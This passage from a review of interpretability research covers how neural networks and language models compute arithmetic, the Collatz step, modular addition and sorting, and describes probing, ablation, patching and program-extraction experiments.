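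Charton and Narayanan conclude that the hard part of the task is controlling the loops, not doing the arithmetic. Gomezjurado Gonzalez (2026), in *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization*, supports this with a task that has no loops, in which networks compute a single step from n to n/2 or 3n + 1. Given enough examples, they reached nearly full accuracy in all six bases tested. Base 6 needed only about 400 different training numbers to reach 90% accuracy, whereas base 8 needed about 6,000, apparently because a carry in base 8 can travel across several digits. However, all six bases were even, and the worst results on long steps had come from odd bases.

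### Did the Collatz networks learn real mathematics?

Charton and Narayanan argue, with good reason, that their networks learn deep mathematical properties of the problem and do not rely on shortcuts. The learned classes are the same in every base and match a theorem about the sequence, whereas in the divisor task they changed with the base, as one would expect of a trick for reading digits. The networks can't be looking up a few common answers either, since the first 50 million odd numbers have 23.5 million different results.

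But the same paper says that the networks do not learn a general algorithm. At the 25% level, a network doesn't need to recognize any ending. It can apply (3n + 1)/4 to every input, which is right for numbers that end in 001. Later levels require telling endings apart, but they still cover only short loops. Even the base-24 network, with 99.7% accuracy, failed on every number whose first loop had 11 or more repetitions. Only about one number in a thousand is of this kind, so these failures barely affect accuracy.

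What the networks learned is best described as a correct algorithm on a restricted domain. Over the whole domain it is a heuristic, though a much better one than one would expect from the accuracy of the weaker networks. Charton and Narayanan compare the restriction to software that handles only 32-bit integers. But a programmer knows where that limit lies, while a network gives equally definite answers inside and outside its own. The test numbers came from the same range as the training numbers, so the study does not show whether answers in the learned classes stay correct for longer numbers.

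Training on more long loops did not remove the restriction. Making first loops of every length from 1 to 16 equally common reduced accuracy to around zero in odd bases and lowered it in most even bases. The opposite happened with divisors. One possible reason is that numbers with k = k′ = 1 then make up only 3% of the training data instead of 25%, so the simplest formula no longer solves many examples and the network has no starting point for learning the rest.

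### What the answers leave open

This kind of study needs a task whose mathematics is understood well enough to know which property to sort the inputs by. *Studying number theory with deep learning* (Lowry-Duda, 2025) searched for that property by comparing networks given different inputs. The task was to tell whether any square larger than 1 divides a number. Checking only small squares such as 4, 9 and 25 already gives about 96.7% accuracy, so Lowry-Duda hid divisibility by these squares by giving the network only the number's remainders after division by each of the first 100 primes. The network still scored 70.6%, compared with 60.8% for always answering "no". A second network given only the remainders for 2 and 3 scored 70.1%, which suggested that the networks were guessing from whether the number was odd or even. About 81% of odd numbers have no square divisor larger than 1, compared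 with only 41% of even numbers, so guessing this way gives 70.3% accuracy.

Lowry-Duda describes the network as predicting the function rather than computing it. The network did no better than guessing on a harder part of the task, determining whether a square-free number has an even or odd number of prime factors. In *On (not) learning the Möbius function*, Pozdnyakov (2026) has since proved that, under certain assumptions about their set-up, several standard learning methods cannot efficiently learn to do this from such remainders.

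Classifying errors by type also works on much larger models, though it explains their errors less completely. *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) found that misaligned digits and mistakes in borderline carries accounted for 63% to 92% of the errors that three leading language models of 2025 made in long addition.

A rule can predict every answer without showing how the network produces it. Charton repeated the divisor experiments with recurrent networks and got broadly similar results, so the same description fits networks that are built differently. In the Collatz task, each pair of loop lengths defines a class of inputs for which the two loops reduce to one fixed formula. With k = 2 and k′ = 1, the answer is always (9n + 5)/8. A network could store a separate formula for each class, or it could insert the loop lengths into one general procedure. Charton and Narayanan observe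 that the network learns each new class as if it already had the general template, but both methods would give the same answers.

It is also unknown how networks in odd bases sort numbers by their binary endings. Charton and Narayanan call this a mystery because, in an odd base, a number's binary ending depends on all its digits. When they trained networks only to convert numbers from one base to another, nearly all failed. Networks trained to report only the two loop lengths did no better in odd bases, always answering 1 and 1, although this task looks easier than computing the full step.

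Examining a network's internals would not necessarily show which method it uses. Gomezjurado Gonzalez found that, in base 8, a linear probe could perfectly recover a number's remainder after division by 16 from a trained network, but also from an untrained network and from the input digits.

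## Small networks taken apart: modular addition and sorting

In a network of one or two layers that does a single task, researchers can follow most of the computation. They write a formula for what they think the network computes, compare it with the network's output scores, and change the network's internals to see whether the answers change as the formula predicts. This can settle questions that the network's answers alone can't, such as whether an odd-looking procedure is a heuristic or a correct algorithm that nobody had thought of.

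### Adding on a circle

Modular addition wraps around like the hours on a clock, so 10 + 3 = 1 (mod 12). The known algorithm adds the numbers and subtracts the modulus p if the sum is p or more. But a network receives each number as an unrelated symbol, with no information about its size, and learns a vector for it, called its embedding.

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained small transformers on addition modulo 59 and examined the embeddings. In many networks, the numbers were evenly spaced around a circle, with the number a at angle wa, where w = 2πk/59 and the whole number k sets the order around the circle. A network could have several circles with different values of k.

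Some of these networks used the Clock algorithm, which Nanda and colleagues had already described. It adds the angles of a and b, then scores each possible answer c by how close its angle is to the total:

Clock: logit(c) = cos(w(a + b − c))

On a 12-hour dial, 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. Their sum, 390°, is the same direction as 30°, where 1 is. Adding angles requires multiplying coordinates, because cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y. Attention can multiply because it scales the information it copies by weights that also depend on the input.

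The Pizza algorithm doesn't need multiplication. It averages the two embeddings, which gives the midpoint between them, somewhere inside the circle. For 10 and 3, the midpoint lies in the direction of 15°, about a quarter of the way from the centre to the edge. Doubling 15° gives 30°, so the answer is again 1. The midpoint is always either at half the total angle or exactly opposite, and doubling gives the same result in both cases. Ordinary neurons can do the doubling with absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, and |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The resulting scores are

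Pizza: logit(c) = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. It is the same for every c, so it doesn't change which answer scores highest, but it shrinks the lead over the nearest wrong answers:

| Sum (mod 12) | Midpoint's distance from centre | Lead with Clock | Lead with Pizza |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 + 6 = 1 | 0.97 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 10 + 3 = 1 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.03 |
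| 10 + 4 = 2 | 0 | 0.13 | 0 |

On a 12-number dial, 10 and 4 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre, which has no angle to double. With 59 numbers, no pair is exactly opposite, but the scores for the most nearly opposite pairs shrink to less than 3% of their full size. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle of a Pizza network's embeddings, the network got 32.8% of sums right, and its accuracy fell to zero at certain values of a − b. With three circles it got 91.4% right. The network also had three other circles, which placed pairs that were nearly opposite on the first three close together, and with all six it made no errors. The Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in the one-circle version's logits, compared with 75% for the Clock formula.

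A single Pizza circle is therefore unreliable, but the complete network is right on all 3,481 possible pairs, which are the only valid inputs. An unfamiliar procedure is a heuristic only if it fails on some valid inputs, so this one is an exact algorithm. It is exact even though it adds up the outputs of individually unreliable circles and looks nothing like the textbook method.

### What moves a network from Clock to Pizza

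Zhong and colleagues suspected that the choice depended on how easily a network could multiply. They introduced an attention rate, α, and replaced each attention weight by a mixture:

new weight = α × (ordinary weight) + (1 − α) × 1

At α = 0, attention copies every position equally and can't multiply, while α = 1 gives an ordinary transformer. Networks trained at low α mostly learned Pizza and those trained at high α mostly learned Clock, with a sharp transition in between. The transition came at a higher α in wider networks, which the researchers attribute to extra width helping the ordinary neurons more than attention.

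This account covers only the networks that arranged their numbers in circles. They made up 34% of the one-layer transformers that reached perfect accuracy, and between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers. Other networks placed the numbers along lines or three-dimensional curves, and Zhong and colleagues did not work out how these compute their answers.

Two later papers argue that Clock and Pizza are not really different. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that each neuron responds to a group of numbers that are close together on one circle, and that the network finds the answer where the groups from several circles overlap. This resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which implies that any number below 91 can be identified from its remainders after division by 7 and 13. For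 example, only 10 leaves remainders of 3 and 10. The number of different circles grows only with the logarithm of the modulus.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, then examined hundreds of trained networks, along with the Clock and Pizza networks that Zhong and colleagues had published. The Clock network's neurons received the same midpoint pattern as the Pizza network's. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that a pure Clock circuit is possible in theory but doesn't arise in ordinary training.

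If they are right, the attention rate doesn't change the algorithm, but it still changes something less fundamental, since the correct logits of the original Pizza network depended strongly on a − b and those of the Clock network did not. Nobody disputes that both networks are exact, but part of the dispute is about how much two computations must share to count as one algorithm, which the measurements can't settle.

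### Two ways to sort a list

It is easy to check whether a network does modular addition exactly when there are only 3,481 possible inputs. Sorting is harder to check, because a network that sorts lists of 16 numbers perfectly may still fail on lists of 100.

In *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer transformers with one attention head per layer to sort randomly ordered lists of K different whole numbers between 1 and N. The network writes the numbers from smallest to largest, so at each step it must find the smallest number in the list that is larger than the one it just wrote. Each network trained on lists of a single length, 16 in most experiments, and reached 100% accuracy at that length.

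The researchers then ablated the second attention layer. Some networks still sorted perfectly, while the accuracy of others dropped to about zero, and none fell in between. Gatmiry and colleagues call the networks that need this layer "two-stage" and the rest "single-stage". Only the two-stage networks stayed almost perfect on longer lists, up to the longest possible list of all N numbers.

In a single-stage network, attention gives most weight to the next number but also some to slightly larger ones. At the training length, an average of about 3.6 numbers each received more than 4% of the weight. The later neurons apparently pick out the right one, and usually succeed even when another number has more weight. But if the network has just written 50 and the list also contains 51, 52, 53 and 54, the candidates are close in value and hard to tell apart. Single-stage networks could not sort a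 shuffled run of even 16 consecutive integers.

In two-stage networks, the layer that matters most depends on the size of the gap to the next number. When the gap is 1, the first attention layer is often enough, and after the ablation most two-stage networks still got these steps right. At larger gaps, the networks rely on the second layer. To test this, Gatmiry and colleagues forced each layer to attend to a number they chose. Forcing the second layer nearly always made the network output that number, whereas forcing the first layer's direct route to the output had less effect as the gap grew.

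At intermediate gaps, the first layer also seems to give the second an upper limit. In one test, the last number written was 250, and the researchers made the first layer attend to various larger numbers. The second layer then mostly attended to numbers between 250 and the one chosen for the first layer, though never much beyond 300. This narrower range may explain why the second layer gives most weight to the correct number about 99.5% of the time at average gaps, compared with 86% for the first.

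### Why longer lists are different

A simple calculation shows why crowding matters more in longer lists. Suppose that v is in the list. The other K − 1 numbers are equally likely to be any of the remaining N − 1, so

chance that v + 1 is also in the list = (K − 1) / (N − 1)

The average gap between neighbours in the sorted list is (N + 1)/(K + 1). With N = 256, this gives:

| List length | Average gap | v + 1 also in list | v + 1, v + 2 and v + 3 all in list |
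|---|---|---|---|
| 16 (training) | 15.1 | 5.9% | 0.02% |
| 64 | 4.0 | 24.7% | 1.5% |
| 128 | 2.0 | 49.8% | 12.2% |
| 256 | 1.0 | 100% | 100% |

A list of 16 contains about one pair of consecutive numbers on average, so the training data for single-stage networks includes many isolated pairs. It hardly ever includes long runs. The chance that all 16 numbers are consecutive is about 1 in 4 × 10²², and training used only about 246 million lists. Single-stage sorting is therefore a heuristic that fails on inputs too rare to affect the training loss.

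Training on longer lists helps networks sort consecutive numbers but makes them worse at handling large gaps between numbers. After training on lists of 64 numbers, single-stage networks sorted runs of consecutive numbers perfectly. But large gaps are rare in such lists, and the largest gap a network could handle shrank as the training length grew. The same was true of two-stage networks, though they typically handled larger gaps. Two-stage networks trained on very short lists, such as four numbers, varied in how well they sorted long ones.

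### The effect of the starting weights

These networks all saw the same training data in the same order, so their random starting weights alone determined which method they learned. When the starting weights in both layers had a scale of 0.01, 26% of networks became two-stage. Raising the second layer's scale to 0.013 increased the share to 100%, while raising the first layer's to 0.012 instead reduced it to 0%. Gatmiry and colleagues suggest that the layer with larger starting weights develops first, and that if the first layer solves the task early, nothing pushes the second to become useful.

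Difficulty and network size also affected the number of stages. Nearly all networks were single-stage when N was 64, and most were two-stage when it was 512. Widening the embeddings from 32 to 80 dimensions reduced the share of two-stage networks from 100% to zero. Starting weights have a milder effect in modular addition, where they determine which circles a network ends up using, according to *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026).

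The advantage of using both layers reversed when the task was to find the smallest number in a list, and single-stage networks did better on longer lists. Two-stage networks had trouble when many numbers were close to the minimum, which happens more often as lists grow. Single-stage networks were weaker on some lists with repeated numbers, but these failures stayed rare on longer lists.

These results count against the idea that simpler solutions generalize better, at least if "simpler" means fewer layers. However, the number of stages predicts length generalization only in the set-up with one attention head per layer. When Gatmiry and colleagues gave each layer two heads, single-stage networks handled long lists well, and so did networks with only one layer.

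### Teaching a network insertion sort

Another approach is to show the network every step of a known algorithm. Insertion sort, for example, goes through a list from left to right and swaps each number with its left neighbour until it is in the right place among those already sorted. CLRS, a standard benchmark for this kind of training, gives the network the intermediate states as "hints" and penalizes it for predicting them wrongly.

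Mylonas and Spyropoulos (2026), in *From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort*, found that the benchmark's standard network made little use of the hints. Over 1,000 training steps, the error on the final answers fell quickly while the error on the hints barely moved. As in the logit lens, they then applied the network's final readout to its intermediate states. After four steps, the readout gave a fully sorted list for 32 of 64 test lists. Insertion sort took at least 14 steps to sort any of these lists. This is good evidence that the network did not use insertion sort, but the test doesn't identify the method it did use, because the readout was not designed for intermediate states.

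Mylonas and Spyropoulos also built a network that does execute insertion sort. They trained it only on lists of 16 numbers, and it correctly sorted every test list of 64 and 128. In this network, the numbers can move only between neighbouring positions, while a separate component gathers information from the whole list and sends it to every position. After each step, every position must return to one of six fixed states, such as "the number now being inserted". The researchers supplied the result of each comparison, the six states and the correct state after every step. But the network sorted no lists, even of length 16, unless they also trained the separate component directly to signal when an insertion was complete.

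A network can learn to follow a known algorithm exactly, but in this case the researchers had to build in most of the algorithm first.

### Turning a network back into a program

One proposal uses RASP, a small programming language whose operations match what a transformer can do, to predict which tasks a transformer will learn in a form that works on inputs of any length. A RASP program can select positions, combine information from them and transform each position separately, but it has no loops.

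Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023), in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, proposed the RASP-Generalization Conjecture. It states that a transformer trained to near-perfect accuracy is likely to length-generalize if three conditions hold:

- A single transformer can represent the correct procedure for inputs of every length.
- The procedure has a short program in RASP-L, a restricted version of the language.
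- The training data are varied enough that no shorter program fits them while failing elsewhere.

The last condition excludes cases like the mostly ascending lists, where "report the last item" was nearly always right. Zhou and colleagues trained a transformer to count from one number to another in sequences of up to 50 numbers, and it was nearly perfect on sequences of 100. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) lists counting, sorting, finding the most frequent item and copying a list without repeats as tasks with known RASP-L programs. Transformers trained on these tasks generalize to longer inputs. Addition, parity and copying with repeats have no known RASP-L program, and transformers trained on them fail on longer inputs. When Zhou and colleagues rewrote addition and parity in a format that allowed a short program, transformers generalized much better.

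The conjecture predicts how a network behaves, not whether its trained weights implement the program. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) also argues that a short program may not make a task easy to learn, because a large transformer with random starting weights mixes many computations together. Sorting has a short RASP-L program, yet most networks in the basic set-up of Gatmiry and colleagues learned a method that failed on longer lists.

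*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) tests whether networks contain such programs by trying to extract them. The method first rewrites a trained transformer as an equivalent program in a version of RASP. The translation is exact only if layer normalization, a rescaling step inside the transformer, behaves like a linear operation. The resulting program can be enormous, so the method then removes every part that makes little difference to the output and replaces learned operations with simple standard ones where it can. An extraction succeeds if the short program gives the same output as the network on at least 90% of random test inputs.

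The method converted a four-layer network that finds the most frequent character in a string into a program of 16,201,616 lines, then cut the program to three. The program counts how often each character occurs and gives the highest score to the most common one. An extracted sorting program gives the most weight to numbers slightly larger than the current one, then keeps only the candidate with the most weight. If no larger number is left, the weight spreads out and the program stops. The sorting program uses a single attention step, as the single-stage networks do, yet it comes from a network that generalizes to longer inputs. This again suggests that the number of stages is not the most important factor.

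### What a failed extraction means

Huang and colleagues could extract programs for all eight algorithmic tasks on which networks length-generalized, but for none of the three on which the networks didn't. They suggest that the networks without extractable programs rely on heuristics or on tangled computations that have no short description.

This is plausible, but a failed extraction is weak evidence about any particular network. In a second set of 17 tasks, which involved recognizing patterns in strings of symbols, networks length-generalized on 14. The method failed on five of those 14, as well as on the three tasks where networks did not generalize. It can fail simply because the layer normalization is not close enough to linear.

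The extracted program also has to match the network's behaviour, including its mistakes, on inputs up to three times as long as those in training. When Huang and colleagues required a match only at training lengths, they could also extract programs from some of the networks that didn't generalize. Those networks followed a compact procedure, but only over a limited range of input lengths.

An extracted program that agrees with the network on 90% of random inputs may still differ from it on the rare inputs that distinguish an algorithm from a heuristic. For example, a random test would almost never include a shuffled run of 16 consecutive integers.

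### Do all networks share one core?

The sorting experiments suggest that networks trained on the same task can learn different algorithms. In *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, Schiffman (2026) argues that such networks have more in common than their weights suggest. An algorithmic core is a small set of directions in a network's activations that is sufficient for the task (the network still works if only the core remains) and necessary for it (the network fails if the core is removed).

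Schiffman trained three one-layer transformers to predict a sequence that moves at random among four states, with fixed probabilities for each move. The networks' weights were almost entirely unrelated, but in each network a core of three dimensions out of 64 was enough to preserve performance. The three cores were nearly perpendicular to one another but carried almost exactly the same information. A simple linear model fitted in each core recovered the main properties of the true probabilities.

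Much of this agreement probably follows from the task. An accurate predictor has to tell four current states apart, which takes three dimensions whatever its method. In modular addition, which allows more solutions, the three networks Schiffman trained all developed rotations but differed in which ones they used and how many. This can be read as one shared algorithm or as different ones, as in the dispute over Clock and Pizza.

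In each of six language models with between 124 million and 32 billion weights, a single direction controlled whether a verb agreed with a singular or a plural subject. After the phrase "The key next to the cabinets", reversing this direction lowered the probability of "is" from 0.51 to 0.01 and raised that of "are" from 0.06 to 0.75. The models therefore share a variable for grammatical number, but they may not compute it in the same way. One model might identify the subject while another relies on rules of thumb about nearby words, and both could store the result in the same way.

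The two kinds of sorting network are a clear counterexample to a strong version of the claim, since they agree on nearly every list of 16 but disagree on longer ones. Schiffman did not test the method on sorting. A core found using only ordinary lists of 16 might miss the difference, because it would only have to preserve performance on those lists.

### From small networks to large ones

Finding a mechanism in a small transformer shows that training can produce it, but not that a particular large model uses it. Researchers have found some mechanisms in both. The program that Huang and colleagues extracted for copying a list finds the earlier occurrence of the current item and outputs whatever came next, and certain attention heads in real language models have been found to do the same. The next section discusses a version of the Clock algorithm that others have found in language models.

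The small networks, however, learned one task from unlimited or nearly complete data, so their weights didn't have to serve any other task. A language model learns arithmetic alongside grammar and facts, and may have several methods for the same problem, each active on different inputs. Huang and colleagues think a whole language model is unlikely to reduce to a short RASP program, though parts of it might.

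An explanation that fits a small network can fail for a slightly larger one. When Gatmiry and colleagues trained four-layer networks to sort, they again found several types of solution, but the neat division of labour by gap size disappeared. They leave open whether starting weights also determine which method is learned by larger models trained on natural data. Their experiments typically used 50 to 100 training runs per setting, which would be prohibitively expensive for a large language model.

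## Networks found to add up many small rules: arithmetic and Othello

Researchers in two lines of work have described what they found inside transformers as a "bag of heuristics". One line examined general language models doing simple arithmetic, and the other examined a smaller model that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello. In both, researchers found neurons that respond to a recognizable pattern and slightly raise the scores of the answers that fit it. There is good evidence that these neurons matter, but it is less clear that they are an alternative to an algorithm, because a network that ran many steps of an algorithm at once might look much the same internally.

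### Finding the parts that do arithmetic

Nikankin and colleagues studied Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J, four models trained on general text, with no extra training on arithmetic. Each question consisted of two numbers, an operator and an equals sign, and the model had to give the answer immediately, as its next token (unit of text). The researchers used only numbers that the model reads as a single token (up to 1,000 in Llama3-8B) and looked for the circuit using only questions that the model got right.

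To find the parts involved, the researchers patched the activations of one attention head or one layer of neurons at a time from one prompt into another, for example from 21 + 17 into 226 − 68. A part mattered if patching it made the original answer, 158, less likely or the other prompt's answer, 38, more likely. Few of Llama3-8B's 1,024 attention heads mattered. Six were enough for addition, subtraction and division, while multiplication needed 20. One head copies the first number to the final position, another copies the operator and another the second number. Linear probes could read off the answer only at the final position and only from layer 16 of 32 onwards, so the neurons in the second half of the network appear to produce it.

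The circuit's faithfulness averaged 0.96, ranging from 0.90 for multiplication to 0.98 for subtraction. But the circuit still contained every layer of ordinary neurons in full, so the score mainly shows that the other attention heads weren't needed. In a more informative step, the researchers patched individual neurons in the later layers and ranked them by effect. Keeping only the top 200 in each of these layers (about 1.5%), or 3,200 neurons per operator, was enough for high faithfulness. Of the neurons important for either of two operators, a little over half were important for both.

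### How the rules combine

The researchers plotted each important neuron's activity for all pairs of numbers, and used the logit lens to see which answers its output favours. On 226 − 68, one active neuron follows the rule mentioned earlier that favours answers between 150 and 180. Another responds to results that end in 8. Together they leave 158, 168 and 178, so other rules have to separate these three. A rule for results that leave a remainder of 2 after division by 3 would be enough. If each of these rules added one point, the scores would be:

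| Answer | Between 150 and 180 | Ends in 8 | Remainder 2 after division by 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 158 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 168 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 178 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 155 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 188 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The third rule is only an illustration, though the researchers did look for patterns based on remainders after division by 3. In the real network, many more neurons contribute, and by unequal amounts. Some respond to only one of the two numbers. For example, one neuron is active on this question because 68 leaves a remainder between 5 and 25 after division by 50. It can't favour the right answer without information about the other number, so later neurons probably use its output.

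A program then compared every important neuron with a set of templates: ranges, remainders, digit patterns, two equal numbers and, for division, small sets of results. If a template fitted k questions, the program took the k questions on which the neuron was most active and counted how many fitted the template. (For rules about the result, it also considered how much the neuron promoted the right answer.) A neuron matched a template if at least 60% of these questions fitted it, and 91% of the neurons matched at least one template.

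That figure is somewhat inflated, because neurons can match broad templates by chance. "The first number is even" fits half of all questions, so a neuron unrelated to even numbers would already match it at about 50%. But for narrow templates, such as results between 150 and 180, a 60% match is very unlikely to be a coincidence.

### Removing the rules

Two ablation experiments tested whether the network uses these neurons as the templates suggest. In the first, Nikankin and colleagues switched off all the neurons that matched a particular rule. They then tested the model on 100 questions to which the rule applied and 100 to which it did not, and repeated this for every rule. The average accuracy in Llama3-8B was:

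| Operation | Rule applies | Rule does not apply |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 56% | 86% |
| Subtraction | 64% | 88% |
| Multiplication | 80% | 89% |
| Division | 78% | 91% |

Accuracy fell further on questions where the rule applied, but the model still answered most of them correctly. The researchers explain this partly by overlap between rules, since others still favour the right answer when one is missing. Some neurons also fail to respond to questions that fit their rule.

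The second experiment started from a question instead of a rule. The researchers worked out which rules should apply to the question and ablated the neurons that best matched them. As a control, they ablated the same number of neurons from rules that should not apply. In both Llama3-8B and Llama3-70B, accuracy fell much further when the rules applied. In Pythia-6.9B, ablating 25 neurons per layer from the rules that applied reduced accuracy to almost zero. This is the best evidence for the rules, because it shows that the numbers in a question are enough to predict which neurons the answer depends on. But it doesn't show that the rules are unconnected, which the word "bag" implies.

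### When the rules fail

The model might get some questions wrong because it has too few rules. If so, fewer rules should apply to the questions it fails, but in a sample of 50 right and 50 wrong answers, more rules applied to the wrong ones. Another possible reason is that the rules apply but favour the right answer too weakly. Their support for the right answer was weaker on the questions the model failed, but only slightly. This measurement covers only the correct answer's score, and the model can also choose a wrong answer because that answer's score is too high.

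Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, studied failures by giving three Llama models the same calculations as symbols, Python code and word problems. The format made a large difference to multiplication, where Llama-3-8B got 75.4% right in symbols, 96.9% in code and 65.3% in words. Yet many of the most important neurons were the same in all three formats, and ablating these shared neurons reduced accuracy in each.

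Naganna and colleagues then took calculations that the model got right when they were written in code or words but wrong when written in symbols, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. This repaired more than 97% of the failed additions and subtractions and 80–85% of the multiplications, while copying randomly chosen neurons repaired almost none. They conclude that the failures come from different activity in one shared circuit rather than from separate circuits.

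The shared neurons suggest that the rules are not tied to one way of writing a sum. On average, only 30.6% of these neurons had exactly the same set of rule types in all three formats, but the sets overlapped considerably. The repairs are less informative about what went wrong. The researchers copied activations from layer 16 onwards, and a probe could read the correct answer from layer 19 in most cases, so they may simply have copied the finished answer.

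Nikankin and colleagues also examined training checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B from step 23,000, the first that was good at arithmetic, to step 143,000. The final rules appeared gradually over this period. At each checkpoint, the neurons that kept their rules to the end accounted for an average of 79% of the rule neurons' total contribution. Ablating the applicable rules also ruined accuracy at every checkpoint, so there was no sign that the rules had replaced an earlier method.

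Nikankin and colleagues point out that these results may not carry over to models that read numbers one digit at a time. Schoolbook addition works on digits, and a model that reads 226 as a single token can't directly separate them. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) nonetheless reports that language models have separate circuits for different digit positions and process numbers digit by digit in simple arithmetic.

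### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied nearly the same models and reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. They tested three models on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B got 77.2% and Llama3.1-8B got 98.0%.

They began with how the models store a single number. In GPT-J, part of the activation rose steadily with the number, while other parts repeated every 2, 5 or 10 numbers. They therefore described the stored number a by nine quantities:

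a, and cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

Each cosine and sine pair places the number on a circle, and adding a steady rise turns the circle into a helix. For example, 36 is six tenths of the way around the circle for T = 10 and 36 hundredths of the way around for T = 100.

To test this description, the researchers patched an activation built only from these nine quantities into a run with a different first number. In GPT-J, this raised the logit of the correct answer by up to 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the real activation and 6.13 for a standard statistical summary of the same size. The helix therefore preserves most of the information the model uses for addition. The standard summary did better for multiplying by 1.5 and dividing by 5, so the models probably store other information about numbers too.

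Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models add with the Clock algorithm, which adds the two numbers' angles on each circle. In GPT-J, a few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the two numbers' helices to the final position. Neurons in layers 14 to 18 then construct the helix for the sum, and later layers turn it into logits.

Why would a model need several circles? Suppose that each circle scores a possible answer by the cosine of its angle from the true sum. For 36 + 59, the lead of 95 over some wrong answers would be:

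| Circle | Over 96 | Over 85 | Over 45 | Over 195 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T = 2 | 2.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| T = 5 | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| T = 10 | 0.19 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| T = 100 | 0.002 | 0.19 | 2.00 | 0 |

The small circles separate 95 from its neighbours, which are almost indistinguishable from it on the large circle. The large circle separates 95 from distant answers with the same last digit. The model needs the steadily rising part to separate 95 from 195, because none of the circles can.

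Kantamneni and Tegmark showed that certain layers turn the two helices into a third, but they could not isolate the calculation that does this, which is the most important step. They suspect it uses a trigonometric identity like the one in the small modular-addition networks. They also say the Clock algorithm may be one of several methods, and they found that the helix for the sum had less influence in Llama3.1-8B than in the other two models.

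Periodic patterns alone are weak evidence for a particular algorithm. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) finds them in transformers, recurrent networks and even simple word embeddings, but a linear classifier can read the remainder from the stored numbers in only some of these models. The evidence for the helix therefore comes mostly from the patching experiments.

### Approximate and exact paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku

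Anthropic traced the same kind of calculation in its model Claude 3.5 Haiku. The method breaks the model's activity into features, patterns that are easier to interpret than single neurons, and follows how they influence one another. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes two parallel paths that the model uses to add 36 and 59. One estimates the size of the sum, and the other works out its last digit.

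On the approximate path, features for numbers near 36 and near 60 activate a feature for sums near 92. On the exact path, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a "lookup" feature for that pair of digits, which favours sums that end in 5. The only number close to 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

The researchers also suppressed individual features. When they suppressed the feature for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98, which has the right tens digit and the last digit that 9 + 9 would give. When they suppressed the feature for a number ending in 9, it answered 91, although 6 + 6 would end in 2. The two paths are clearly separable, but the features do not behave exactly as their labels imply.

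Lookup features serve a purpose that a simple neuron can't. Suppose a neuron adds a contribution from the first number to a contribution from the second, and is active if the total is positive. Then

total(1, 4) + total(2, 3) = total(1, 3) + total(2, 4)

because both sides contain the same four contributions. If the neuron is active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it must also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, so it can't detect "the sum is 5". An intermediate layer that recognizes particular combinations avoids the problem. A network of simple neurons may therefore need something like a table of cases even if it is adding correctly.

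The lookup feature for 6 and 9 is also active outside explicit sums, for example in a reference to volume 36 of a journal that began in 1960, where the model has to predict the year 1995 (1959 + 36). When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

When the researchers asked the model how it got 95, it described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. According to Anthropic, the model learned to describe arithmetic from explanations that people wrote, but had to develop its own way of doing it. Anthropic also says that the tracing captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts, and that some of what it shows may be an artifact of the tools. So although the tracing can show that the two paths exist, it can't rule out that the model sometimes carries a 1.

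### One mechanism at two levels

*Addition in Four Movements* (2025) divides this research into work that finds algorithms and work that finds heuristics. The two descriptions overlap. A neuron that responds to sums ending in 8 follows a rule about the last digit, and is also periodic, since it activates once every ten numbers. A neuron that responds to sums between 150 and 180 carries the same approximate information as the large circle and the steadily rising part of the helix.

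*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) tested this connection directly by asking Llama-3.1-8B questions such as which month comes six months after August. The model adds 6 and 8 to get 14 and then converts 14 into February, even though it stores the months in a circle and could have moved six places around it. When the researchers patched the relevant part of its activations into an ordinary addition question, the model tended to answer 14. Sometimes it answered 114, as one would expect if the patch carried the sum's position on the circles that represent numbers but not its hundreds digit.

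The researchers traced most of the addition in layer 18 to 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the layer's total. Ablating them reduced accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%. Keeping them and ablating all the others in the layer left accuracy at 86%. The 28 neurons fall into groups that are active every 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100 numbers, and each group writes its output onto a circle with the same period.

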